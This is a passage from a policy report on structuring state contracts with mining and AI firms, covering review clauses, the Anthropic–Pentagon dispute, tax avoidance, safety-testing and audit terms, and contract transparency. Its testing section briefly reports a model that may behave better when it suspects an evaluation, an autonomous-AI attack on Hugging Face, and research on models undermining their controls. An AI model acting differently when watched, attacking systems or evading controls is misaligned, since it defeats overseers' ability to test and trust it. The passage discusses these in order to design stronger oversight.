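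The two sides settled in November 2025. Barrick dropped its arbitration claim, while Mali dropped its charges, freed the employees and gave back control of the mine. According to press reports, Barrick would pay about $430 million and accept the new code. Barrick's mining permit for Loulo was due to expire in February 2026, so Mali could also offer a renewal, which Barrick could not easily win from a tribunal.

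The delay was expensive for both sides, because gold rose from about $2,650 an ounce to more than $4,000 during the arbitration. The complex had produced roughly 720,000 ounces in 2024, and at that rate the price increase alone was worth about $1 billion a year. Mali got much of what it wanted, but companies will consider what happened to the four employees when deciding where to build their next mine.

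Venezuela, Liberia and Mali all obtained new terms from companies that could go to arbitration, so Sauvant and Wells overstate their case if they mean that treaties prevent renegotiation. But these are famous cases, and a government that gave up after a letter from a company's lawyers would not make the news. Their advice holds either way, because the alternatives were 12 years of litigation, a lucky combination of donors and publicity, or arrests.

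Treaty protection would probably matter less for AI firms than for data center owners. Spending $2 billion on a data center is an investment by almost any definition, but selling a ministry a subscription to a model is mostly a sale. Arbitrators have often looked for a longer commitment of capital, with some risk, before accepting a claim. But an AI firm may not need a tribunal to resist new terms, since it can often decline to renew the service.

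### How review clauses work

A periodic review clause makes it normal to ask for changes, so a government that uses the clause cannot fairly be accused of breaking its word. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Review Mechanisms in Natural Resource Contracts* describes clauses that require the parties to meet at set intervals and consider whether circumstances have changed since they signed.

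The simplest clauses set dates. A model farmland contract from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) requires an annual meeting to discuss progress and a fuller review every five years. Contracts can also list events that open talks at other times. The IISD model lists large changes in exchange rates or operating costs, missed targets for jobs or local processing, and a failure to reach net-zero emissions. Listed events open talks when the parties need them, which fixed dates may not do, but dates are easier to agree on. The parties may dispute whether an event has happened, so the clause needs numbers, and "operating costs rise by 25% within two years" is much better than "costs change substantially".

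The clause must also define its scope. Some clauses open the whole contract, while others open only named articles, such as the one on royalties. A narrow scope reassures lenders, who don't want the repayment terms reopened every five years, but a wide scope helps a government that couldn't predict what would matter.

The most important part of a review clause is what happens if talks fail, and most clauses are weak on this point. Columbia's researchers compared review provisions in resource contracts and found that most only require the parties to talk. Under such a clause, a company that likes the present terms can comply by attending meetings without agreeing to any changes.

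The contract for one of the world's largest copper mines, in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea, had such a clause. The government renegotiated the mine's terms in 1974 and obtained a right to review them every seven years. The 1981 review produced no new agreement, partly because the national and provincial governments disagreed. Local anger over money and pollution grew, and attacks closed the mine in 1989, at the start of a civil war. The review had given Bougainville's people no way to get a result, though a better clause might not have prevented the war, which had many causes.

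Long-term gas contracts in Europe show that a review can change the terms even when one side objects. Many let either side ask for a new price every few years and go to arbitration if they can't agree. In 2013 a tribunal ordered Russia's Gazprom to repay the German utility RWE part of what RWE had paid since 2010, and to link the price partly to the gas market. Both sides knew before such talks began that a tribunal could impose a price, so neither could gain much by stalling.

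| If talks fail | Who gains |
|---|---|
| The old terms continue | Whoever prefers the old terms |
| An independent expert decides | Whoever has the better evidence |
| An arbitrator must choose one side's final offer | Whoever makes the more reasonable offer |
| Either side may leave | Whoever can more easily replace the other |

The third arrangement works well for prices. If a firm asks for $20 million, a ministry offers $8 million and the arbitrator thinks $12 million is fair, the ministry wins because its offer is closer. The firm would have won if it had asked for $15 million. Each side therefore has a reason to move toward the middle, and they will often settle without the arbitrator.

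Most clauses could be stronger without deterring companies. The contract might let the expert decide only the price, within a set range, such as a royalty of 3% to 6%. Payment terms that adjust automatically can handle changes that both sides can predict and measure, which leaves fewer subjects for the review.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, sought new terms from Anthropic with no agreed procedure for resolving a deadlock. The fullest primary account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

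American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defense customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

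That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. The two sides exchanged draft wording from December until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

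Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the law defines as the danger that an adversary might sabotage a national security system or secretly tamper with it. The department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Yet on March 4 the official who had written the department's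 risk memorandum wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract wording.

The department had a serious argument. That official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a weaker one for making an aircraft parts company stop using Claude for payroll.

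Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to blacklist it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March, and again on August 27 after seeing the government's evidence. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. She noted that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to appeal. A week later the Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist, but *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was not entirely united.

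On September 25, Anthropic lost by two votes to one in the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the second law, passed in 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude. In April, the judges had declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

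The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. The appeals court found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, and Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

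### What a buyer government can learn from it

The department's initial request was an ordinary renegotiation. It had accepted the two bans, then changed its policy and wanted the bans removed before it expanded its use of the model. Anthropic did not breach the contract by refusing. The department then used public powers that no private customer has, much as Mali did with Barrick, though the department took no property and arrested nobody.

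Few other governments could copy Washington's approach. If Chile's government stopped its ministries from using OpenAI's products, the firm would lose a small customer. Washington could threaten Anthropic's business with thousands of contractors in its home market, but it still did not get the two bans removed. A government with several possible suppliers would usually do better to move its work gradually to one that offers the terms it wants. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many others to choose from.

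In mining, the state normally wants stricter safety rules and the company resists them, but in this dispute the company wanted to keep limits that the government wanted to remove. A review clause that let a government impose new permitted uses could therefore make an AI agreement less safe. So neither side should be able to force a change in permitted uses on the other, though each should be able to leave in an orderly way.

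An agreed procedure would have helped both sides. They could have settled in advance how to handle urgent exceptions, and a 60-day deadline would have left more room to compromise than a three-day one. The procedure might not have produced an agreement, since the two sides disagreed about a principle, but the department could have replaced Claude without claiming that the company was a likely saboteur.

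### A review clause for an access deal

An AI contract can tie a review to the testing of each new model, an occasion that most mining contracts lack. As the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains, Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace the old one instead of updating it like ordinary software. The Defense Department and cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it.

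| Part of the clause | Outline of the term |
|---|---|
| New model generation | The firm gives 90 days' notice before it replaces or withdraws the model in use |
| Capability threshold | An independent evaluator named in the contract finds that a model has reached a level listed in an annex, such as planning and carrying out a cyberattack without help |
| Serious incident | A death or serious injury, theft of the model, loss of an essential service for 24 hours, or harmful action outside the model's permissions |
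| Scope | Testing, security, permitted uses, price and technical support |
| During the talks | The old model and terms continue, but after an incident the government may suspend the affected use immediately |
| Timetable | 45 days of talks, then 15 days with a mediator |
| If talks fail on price | An arbitrator chooses one side's final offer |
| If talks fail on testing or security | An independent expert decides |
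| If talks fail on permitted uses | The old limits stay, and either side may leave after 180 days of continued service |

Suppose a benefits agency uses the clause when its supplier announces a new model. The agency reruns its private set of old cases and finds that the new model makes fewer errors but costs 30% more per case. It can negotiate the price for two months while the old model keeps working. If the new model had also reached the cyberattack threshold, the agency would probably want to limit which government systems the model could enter, and the independent expert could require that limit even if the firm objected.

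A firm could reasonably object that it may release several models a year, and that separate clauses with 30 governments could keep its lawyers in permanent negotiation. The clause should allow only one full review a year unless there is an incident or a model reaches a threshold. Between reviews, the agency could accept a new model on the old terms after a short test. Governments could also share one annex of thresholds, which would reduce negotiation for the firm and save the governments money.

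Keeping an old model running takes chips the firm would rather use for something else. It is fair for a government to pay for this, and the obligation should end after about a year. Firms may also fear that officials will use an incident as an excuse to demand a lower price, so a review after an incident should cover only testing, security and the affected uses.

The most difficult objection to the clause is that it could give a firm a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since reporting one would open a painful negotiation. An outside evaluator reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the firm knows its model best. The contract could guarantee that a firm keeps its current price for a year if it promptly reports that its model has crossed a threshold, whatever new tests it then has to run. A firm that hid the result would lose that protection and have to cover the government's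 costs.

A firm could refuse to sign. That is a serious risk for a small country, which might start by asking for notice of new models, a fixed timetable and the 180 days of continued service, since these place little burden on the firm. A large buyer, or several small ones negotiating together, could ask for the whole clause.

The clause would need changes for other agreements. In a hosting deal, a review could follow each large delivery of chips, but it should not reopen the repayment terms while the project still owes lenders money. In a data deal, the review has to come before the firm trains another model on the records.

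## Obligations the state can verify

A review clause can require a firm to test each new model, but the government also needs to know whether the firm ran the tests. Economists call this a problem of hidden action, in which one party cannot observe what the other does after signing. Guyana faced a different problem before signing, called hidden information, because Esso knew more than the government about an oil field that neither side could change. Hidden action involves continuing choices. A mining company decides every day how much to spend on safety and what to charge its own affiliates, and even a perfect geological survey would not reveal those decisions.

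Results are also weak evidence of conduct. If a mine employs few local engineers, the ministry cannot tell from the payroll whether the company ignored its promise to hire them or found few who were qualified.

Suppose a duty costs a firm $20 million a year. Reputation aside, the firm saves money by skipping it unless the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the state detects and proves the breach, is at least $20 million.

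| Chance of detection and proof | Penalty needed ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 200 |
| 25% | 80 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 100% | 20 |

Vague wording weakens deterrence as much as poor inspection does. If inspectors catch half of all breaches but the firm wins half of the resulting disputes because the wording is unclear, the chance that a breach is penalized falls to 25%, and the penalty needed to deter it doubles to $80 million. A memorandum of understanding usually carries no penalty, so better inspection only makes the firm more likely to be embarrassed by a breach.

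### How profits leave the country

The problem is clearest in taxation. Profit shifting is when a multinational company earns profits in a high-tax country but reports them in a low-tax one. It often does this through transfer prices, the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Tax law generally requires these prices to match what unrelated companies would have agreed on.

Suppose a mine produces ore worth $100 million at a cost of $60 million, in a country that taxes profits at 30%. It sells the ore to a sister company in a country that taxes them at 5%, and the sister company resells it for $100 million. The table is in millions of dollars.

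| | Sale to sister company at 100 | Sale to sister company at 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Mine's profit | 40 | 28 |
| Tax in the mining country | 12 | 8.4 |
| Sister company's profit | 0 | 12 |
| Tax in the other country | 0 | 0.6 |
| Group's total tax | 12 | 9 |

The discount costs the mining country $3.6 million and saves the group $3 million. *Tax Avoidance in Sub-Saharan Africa's Mining Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study by Albertin, Yontcheva and colleagues (2021), describes a similar case in Liberia. A mining company sold its entire output through an affiliate in a low-tax country. It adjusted the price for the quality of the ore, which is normal, and then took further unexplained discounts for marketing and other costs. The adjustments and discounts cut the value of shipments by more than 10% and moved about $500 million of profit abroad over several years.

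Companies also shift profits with loans. In an example from the IMF study, a mine costs €1 billion and its parent company lends it money at 8% interest. If the loan is €900 million instead of €100 million, the mine deducts €64 million more in interest each year, and the state loses €19.2 million in tax at a 30% rate. A company in Sierra Leone borrowed from its own group at 16 percentage points above a standard bank rate. Mali limited the interest rate that companies could deduct, but one company kept its deduction the same by borrowing more at a lower rate.

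Loans can leave a state with no dividends from its shares in a mine. In Ghana, a parent company financed a whole project with interest-bearing loans and decided that the local company would pay no dividends until it had repaid them.

African countries lose an estimated $600 million a year in corporate income tax because mining companies shift profits, according to the IMF study. The range is roughly $450 million to $730 million, with an upper bound of $1.5 billion. The estimate is based on a statistical pattern, not a tally of audited cases. When the gap between a mining country's tax rate and the rates its companies' affiliates pay widens by one percentage point, mining companies report about 3.5% less profit there, more than double the effect across all industries. The estimate excludes oil and gas, and any lost royalties would be additional.

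Governments also lose revenue through terms they agree to openly, and auditors cannot recover that revenue. An investor in Guinea-Bissau proposed tax and royalty reductions that would have cost the government about $400 million over the life of one mine.

The best defenses reduce what officials have to observe. A state can charge its gold royalty on the metal in each shipment at the international price, regardless of the invoice price. It can also cap total interest deductions. Albertin, Devlin and Yontcheva (2021), in *Countering Tax Avoidance in Sub-Saharan Africa's Mining Sector*, report that limits on interest deductions halved companies' response to differences in tax rates between countries. Such limits will sometimes restrict deductions on honest loans, but a small tax office can apply them.

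### Local suppliers and local skills

Promises to buy from local firms raise the same difficulty. Jeff Geipel, who leads Engineers Without Borders Canada's program on local purchasing by mines, read 35 mining, oil and gas contracts for CONNEX and found five kinds of clause.

| Clause | What the company must do | What an official must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Best efforts | Prefer national suppliers "where possible" | That buying locally was possible |
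| Preference with a threshold | Buy locally if, for example, the price is within 10% of the foreign price | Both prices, and that the quality is comparable |
| Tender process | Publish tenders nationally, in the national language | That the notices appeared |
| Procurement plan | Submit a plan, and usually report on progress | That the company followed the plan |
| Reporting | List what it bought and from whom | That the list is complete |

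Most of the clauses on buying local products avoid strict duties. Geipel finds "best efforts" wording hard to enforce, partly because officials often don't know enough to challenge a company that says a local product isn't good enough. A price threshold helps, but the two sides can still argue about quality. Preferences for local products also appear to conflict with World Trade Organization investment rules, which partly explains why so many contracts are vague. Reports are useful only if someone reads them, and Geipel says they usually go unread. He suggests that governments estimate the cost of monitoring and fund it from one of their revenue streams.

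The tender clause is probably the best choice for a weak ministry, because an official can check compliance in a newspaper or on a website. It gives local firms a chance to bid but doesn't guarantee them sales.

The promise to "work to provide priority access" to computers at Narvik is a best-efforts clause. A better version would promise to fill at least 95% of Norwegian researchers' requests for up to 2,000 chips within 48 hours. The site's scheduling records would then settle most disputes. A duty to share only spare capacity would be much harder to check. In the same CONNEX collection, the infrastructure adviser Kees Hörchner explains that a mining railway's spare capacity depends on how its main user runs the trains and how much capacity that user expects to need later. Hörchner recommends that the contract set out how to calculate capacity and that an independent party apply the method,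 an approach that would also work for chips.

Skills are harder to measure than purchases. After its nationalization, Saudi Aramco introduced an "In-Kingdom Value Add" score for its suppliers. According to Yew and colleagues, the score considers training for Saudis, salaries paid to them and research done in the country. They propose a similar measure for AI deals, which would cover whether trainees learn skills that work with any supplier, where a model runs, how much access local institutions have to it, and whether those institutions can modify it without the supplier's software.

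A score of this kind measures spending better than learning, because a company can earn credit for a course that teaches nobody anything useful. For an AI deal, a government could add a yearly practical test. Locally trained staff would move one working system to another supplier's model without the first firm's help, and the government would record how long it took. If the move took 60 days in both the first and third years, the training mostly taught staff how to use the first firm's product.

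### Deadlines, bonds and audits

A work program lists what a company must do by set dates, such as drilling two wells within three years, and the company loses some or all of its rights if it doesn't. The contracts from Belize and Afghanistan described earlier use such terms. The state can see whether a well exists, so it doesn't have to prove the company's motives or calculate damages. But a company may drill a cheap, pointless well just to keep its license, so the contract should specify the depth and the target.

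A work program transfers easily to hosting deals. A contract could let a developer reserve 200 megawatts of grid capacity and require it to give back half if it isn't using at least 50 megawatts by a fixed date. The contract should define what counts as use, or the developer could plug in old chips just to keep the capacity.

An environmental bond protects the state if a mining company fails to clean up its site. Suppose closing a mine safely will cost $80 million. When the ore runs out, the local company may have no money, and its parent may let it go bankrupt. If the state already holds an $80 million bank guarantee, it can use that money for the cleanup. The company gets the guarantee back only when inspectors approve the work, so it has a reason to prove that the work is done.

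A company's promise to pay for future damage has to be guaranteed by someone other than the company. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post cleanup bonds before they mine, but some states let large companies guarantee their own cleanup. Three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with over $2 billion of these self-guarantees outstanding. An AI firm's promise to pay compensation after a safety failure has the same weakness, because the failure itself may bankrupt the firm.

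In an access deal, a ministry could hold back part of the fee until an independent expert confirms that the firm has delivered its tests and reports. On a contract worth $10 million a year, a 10% holdback is only $1 million, which is enough to get a late report delivered but would not make a firm spend $20 million on testing.

Audit rights should let the state inspect the records of a company and its affiliates, because the Liberian mine's own books would show the discount but not what the affiliate did to earn it. The state also has to give its auditors enough time. According to the IMF study, Liberian auditors usually had several months to finish an audit, and their managers judged them partly on whether they met that deadline. Auditing a multinational mining company could take a year or more, so auditors had a reason to choose easier cases.

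Brauch and colleagues recommend two further remedies for missed duties in the climate clauses of mining contracts. The first is to make the parent company liable along with its local subsidiary, which may have few assets. The second is step-in rights, which let the state perform a company's duty during a climate emergency and charge the company if its breach was the cause. Similarly, if an AI firm misses a testing deadline, its contract could let the ministry hire its own evaluator and bill the firm. The firm would have to grant access to the model in advance, because the ministry can't step in without it.

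### Testing, incidents and security

For each safety term, a contract should say what counts as a breach, who could detect it and what would follow.

| Safety term | A breach the state could prove | Who could detect it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing access | The named testers don't get the model and agreed tools 30 days before release | The testers | The ministry keeps the old model at the old price |
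| Incident reports | The firm doesn't report an incident on an agreed list within 72 hours | Employees, victims, the data center's owner or another government | The firm repays part of its fee, and the ministry may suspend the affected use |
| Security | The firm lacks a required control, such as a limit on who can copy the model | An outside inspection team | The firm has 30 days to fix the problem, then loses sensitive work |

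**Testing access** is the easiest term to enforce because the testers know whether they have it. Britain has the most experience through its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release. The safeguard tests on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that a government team can do useful work without owning the model. But the institute depends on the firms' cooperation because Britain's memoranda don't bind them.

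Even a good test can give the wrong answer if the model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A mine manager can also tidy up before an inspection, but an inspector can arrive unannounced or examine old records. AI testers need something similar, such as access to records of what the model did while the firm's own staff were using it.

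Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to look inside the firm. Some of the most serious dangers may arise while employees are using a model that has not been released. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the failure behind an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the failure arose much earlier in development.

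Both firms have now given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says that the company cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. It compares the evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because METR can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change.

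OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.

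These terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter an employee who knows about a hidden problem. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

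Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem right. Before these programs, outsiders mostly tested models from outside the firm, so even limited access inside it should raise the chance of detecting a problem. But finding one has no set consequence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI and elsewhere, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Pilots of six weeks and four months do not meet the first of these recommendations.

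Redactions and delays need limits too. A firm has good reasons to remove details that would help a thief or a competitor. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw, but without a deadline the delay could last until the firm has replaced the model. A government could ask for an unredacted copy, which it would be bound to keep secret, and for a maximum delay of 90 days.

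Apollo won the right to explain publicly what conditions and limits OpenAI placed on its work. Every government that relies on an outside evaluator should insist that the evaluator have the same right. This hardly burdens an honest firm, and it stops a firm from presenting a narrow review as a general finding of safety.

If a ministry receives no incident reports for a year, it can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the firm kept quiet. A mining accident usually leaves injured workers and families who will talk, but an AI model that copied files it wasn't supposed to touch may leave a record only on the firm's own computers. The contract should therefore list the kinds of incident the firm must report and require a senior executive to sign a statement each year that it has reported all of them, because a false statement is easier to punish than silence. Employees also need legal protection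 if they report what the firm left out, and a contract with a ministry can't fully provide that.

Security terms should require specific controls, such as limits on who can copy the model, rather than a guarantee that nobody will steal it. A skilled thief may leave no trace, so the ministry might never learn that the guarantee was broken. An outside team can check now whether the controls are in place. These checks don't prove that the model is secure, but they let the ministry enforce the controls before a theft.

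### OpenAI's data center commitments

OpenAI made more concrete promises about its data centers on November 5, 2026. Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that this was two days after Democrats won Congress on a campaign that backed limits on data center construction. A local official could check some of the commitments much more easily than others.

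| Commitment | How an official could check it |
|---|---|
| Pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need | From utility bills and construction invoices |
| Give "financial assurances" against cancellations and delays | From the guarantee, if it names an amount and a bank |
| Use less power when demand is very high | From the meter |
| Share construction plans and noise projections before building | By the date they appear, then with a sound meter |
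| Provide information on expected jobs | From payrolls, though a forecast isn't a promise to hire |
| Avoid non-disclosure agreements, except to protect secrets and security | Officials would know if they had signed one, but "competitively sensitive" is a broad exception |

The financial assurances matter most if a project fails. Suppose a utility builds a $150 million power line for a data center that never opens, and 500,000 households have to pay for it. Each would owe $300. A bank guarantee for the full amount would cover the cost, but a guarantee for a tenth of that amount would still leave each household owing $270.

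OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* calls the package a National Community Compact. The company plans to publish a local version for each site and update it every year. For a site in Ohio, OpenAI promises an annual report on local hiring, community investment, and water and energy use. A letter to Texas in August offered "accurate and timely information", which is much harder to hold a company to.

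The promises are narrow. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that the power pledge covers future American campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, so it would not have covered Narvik. SB Energy, not OpenAI, is developing the Ohio site, so officials there should make sure the local compact binds whoever owns the building. Any government can copy the list of promises into a planning permit, and an owner that breaks one could then lose its permission to operate.

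### Why not put the duties in law?

OpenAI itself wants lawmakers to make some of these commitments mandatory for every company. Writing about mining, Brauch and colleagues at the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment argue more broadly that domestic law is the ideal way to regulate mines and that contracts are a stop-gap where the law is missing. Where laws exist, they want contracts to refer to and strengthen them.

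A law covers firms without a state contract, and it doesn't expire when a contract does. A minister can't trade it away for a better price. A regulator can also learn from many firms, while a ministry with a single AI contract sees only one. Three American states have begun to regulate large developers of frontier models this way.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
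| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any American state.

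The California and Illinois laws help detect unreported incidents. California protects the employees most likely to know about them, and Illinois will add auditors to look for them. But each firm writes its own safety framework, much as mining companies write the procurement plans that Geipel found in their contracts, and a vague framework contains few commitments the firm could breach. The audits will be most useful if auditors also assess whether the framework is good enough.

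The penalties are also small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of a covered firm's revenue. Even if detection were certain, a firm would save money by paying that fine instead of performing a duty that costs $20 million. The law therefore has to rely on repeat fines, bad publicity and executives' reluctance to break it.

A small country has a harder problem, because a firm can avoid its law by staying away. If a firm earns a profit of $5 million a year there and a new law requires tests costing $20 million, the firm will probably withdraw, leaving the country with no model to apply the law to. California is home to several of these firms and New York is a huge market, so neither runs the same risk.

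A contract suits the small country better, since it offers the firm something in return. A ministry could require the firm to send it every incident report and audit that the firm must give to regulators in California, New York or Illinois, on the same day the regulators receive it. The firm has already paid to produce these documents, so sending copies adds little cost. The contract can also give the small country a remedy, such as a refund or the right to end the contract. This matters because New York's officials have no duty to enforce their law on Chile's behalf.

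Foreign reports will contain little information about how a model performs in Chile's hospitals or benefits offices, so the contract also needs a few local duties. The country should still pass a basic incident-reporting law that is easy to follow, and could work with its neighbors to tighten it later.

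## Publishing contracts and payments

A ministry that checks a mine or an AI firm without help finds only what its staff have time to look for. If it publishes the documents, journalists, other governments and its own auditors can check them too. Oil and mining countries disclose what companies pay the state, what their contracts require, and who owns the companies.

Payment reports, contracts and ownership registers are more useful when all three are published. Suppose a mine reports that it paid $18 million in royalties. Nobody can check whether that is the right amount without the contract, which sets the royalty at 3% of sales. If export records show sales of $900 million, the mine owed $27 million and underpaid by $9 million. The ownership register might then help explain why nobody collected the rest, for example by showing that the mine belongs to the minister's brother.

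### How EITI works

EITI began in the early 2000s as a way to compare what companies said they paid with what governments said they received. It requires each member country to set up a national group of officials, companies and civil society organizations. Each side appoints its own representatives, so a minister can't choose the civil society members. The group decides which payments are large enough to report, oversees the reports and publishes records of its meetings. Governments must now also disclose production, exports and a register of licenses. Companies must name the people who ultimately own or control them, and EITI encourages countries to set the ownership threshold for this at 10% or lower.

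EITI scores each country out of 100 in a process called validation. A country that does badly can be suspended, and one that repeatedly fails to improve can lose its membership. Honduras lost its membership in March 2025 because its government had stopped taking part, while the United Kingdom scored 87.5 that November, according to EITI's *2025 Progress Report*. ThisDay's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026) reports that EITI's board refused Nigeria a 12-month validation extension that year.

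Since January 1, 2021, members of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) have had to publish every new oil, gas and mining contract or license in full, including annexes and later amendments. They must publish older ones only if the parties amend them, though EITI encourages them to publish the rest. In its guidance, EITI rejects redacted contracts and summaries, even as a temporary measure, because they could increase suspicion and delay legal reform.

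Many EITI members have not published all their mining contracts. EITI's *The Critical Minerals Rush* (2023), written with the mining industry body ICMM, found that of 48 countries that report on mining, 11 published all or nearly all of their mining contracts, 20 published some and 17 published none. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Unfinished Business* found that only ten member countries had listed their active contracts, as the rules require. Without the list, the public cannot tell which contracts are missing. The Democratic Republic of Congo scored 90 out of 100 for contract transparency in 2022, even though campaigners were still asking for its latest agreement with the mining investor Dan Gertler.

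EITI's *Countries* listed 55 members in March 2026, six of them suspended. Another eight countries had left or been expelled, including the United States and Azerbaijan. Burkina Faso's departure in December 2026 brought the total to 54, if no other country has joined or left since March.

Burkina Faso, which mined 94 tonnes of gold in 2025, has quit the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). Its finance minister complained that the EITI had drifted away from matching company payments with government receipts, and he rejected its remarks about civic freedom (Mensah, 2026, *Burkina Faso quits global mining transparency body*). A new state secretariat will track mining revenue instead. The government says it needs a monitoring tool suited to "economic sovereignty" (Levalois, 2026, *Industries extractives : Le Burkina Faso justifie son retrait de l'Initiative ITIE*). The secretariat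 may well catch companies that underpay, but it will report to the president and prime minister, so it is unlikely to expose their friends. The government has not said whether companies or civil society will have seats on it.

### How publication could help

Publishing contracts could help other governments learn the going terms. When Shemberg studied stabilization clauses in 2008, no public collection of such contracts existed. By October 2023, the website ResourceContracts.org held more than 2,900 documents from 99 countries. A minister who is offered a 2% royalty can now look up what the same company pays in a neighboring country. If the neighbor gets 5%, the difference on a mine with $500 million in annual sales is $15 million a year.

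Publishing contracts also helps a country's own officials. EITI (2022) points out that publication gives every government agency the same information about a company's duties. Without it, a tax office or environmental inspector may never see a contract that the mining ministry signed.

Publishing contracts also lets citizens object to bad terms. After BP published its pipeline contracts with Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey in 2003, Amnesty International argued that Turkey might have to compensate the companies for enforcing new laws on labor or the environment. According to *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights*, BP then amended the contracts with a "Human Rights Undertaking", partly to stop the stabilization clauses from weakening human rights protection. The critics needed the text to identify the problem. But all three governments had already signed, so the critics depended on BP's willingness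 to change the terms. Publishing a draft before signature would have given them a better chance of getting changes, though it would also have exposed each side's bargaining position.

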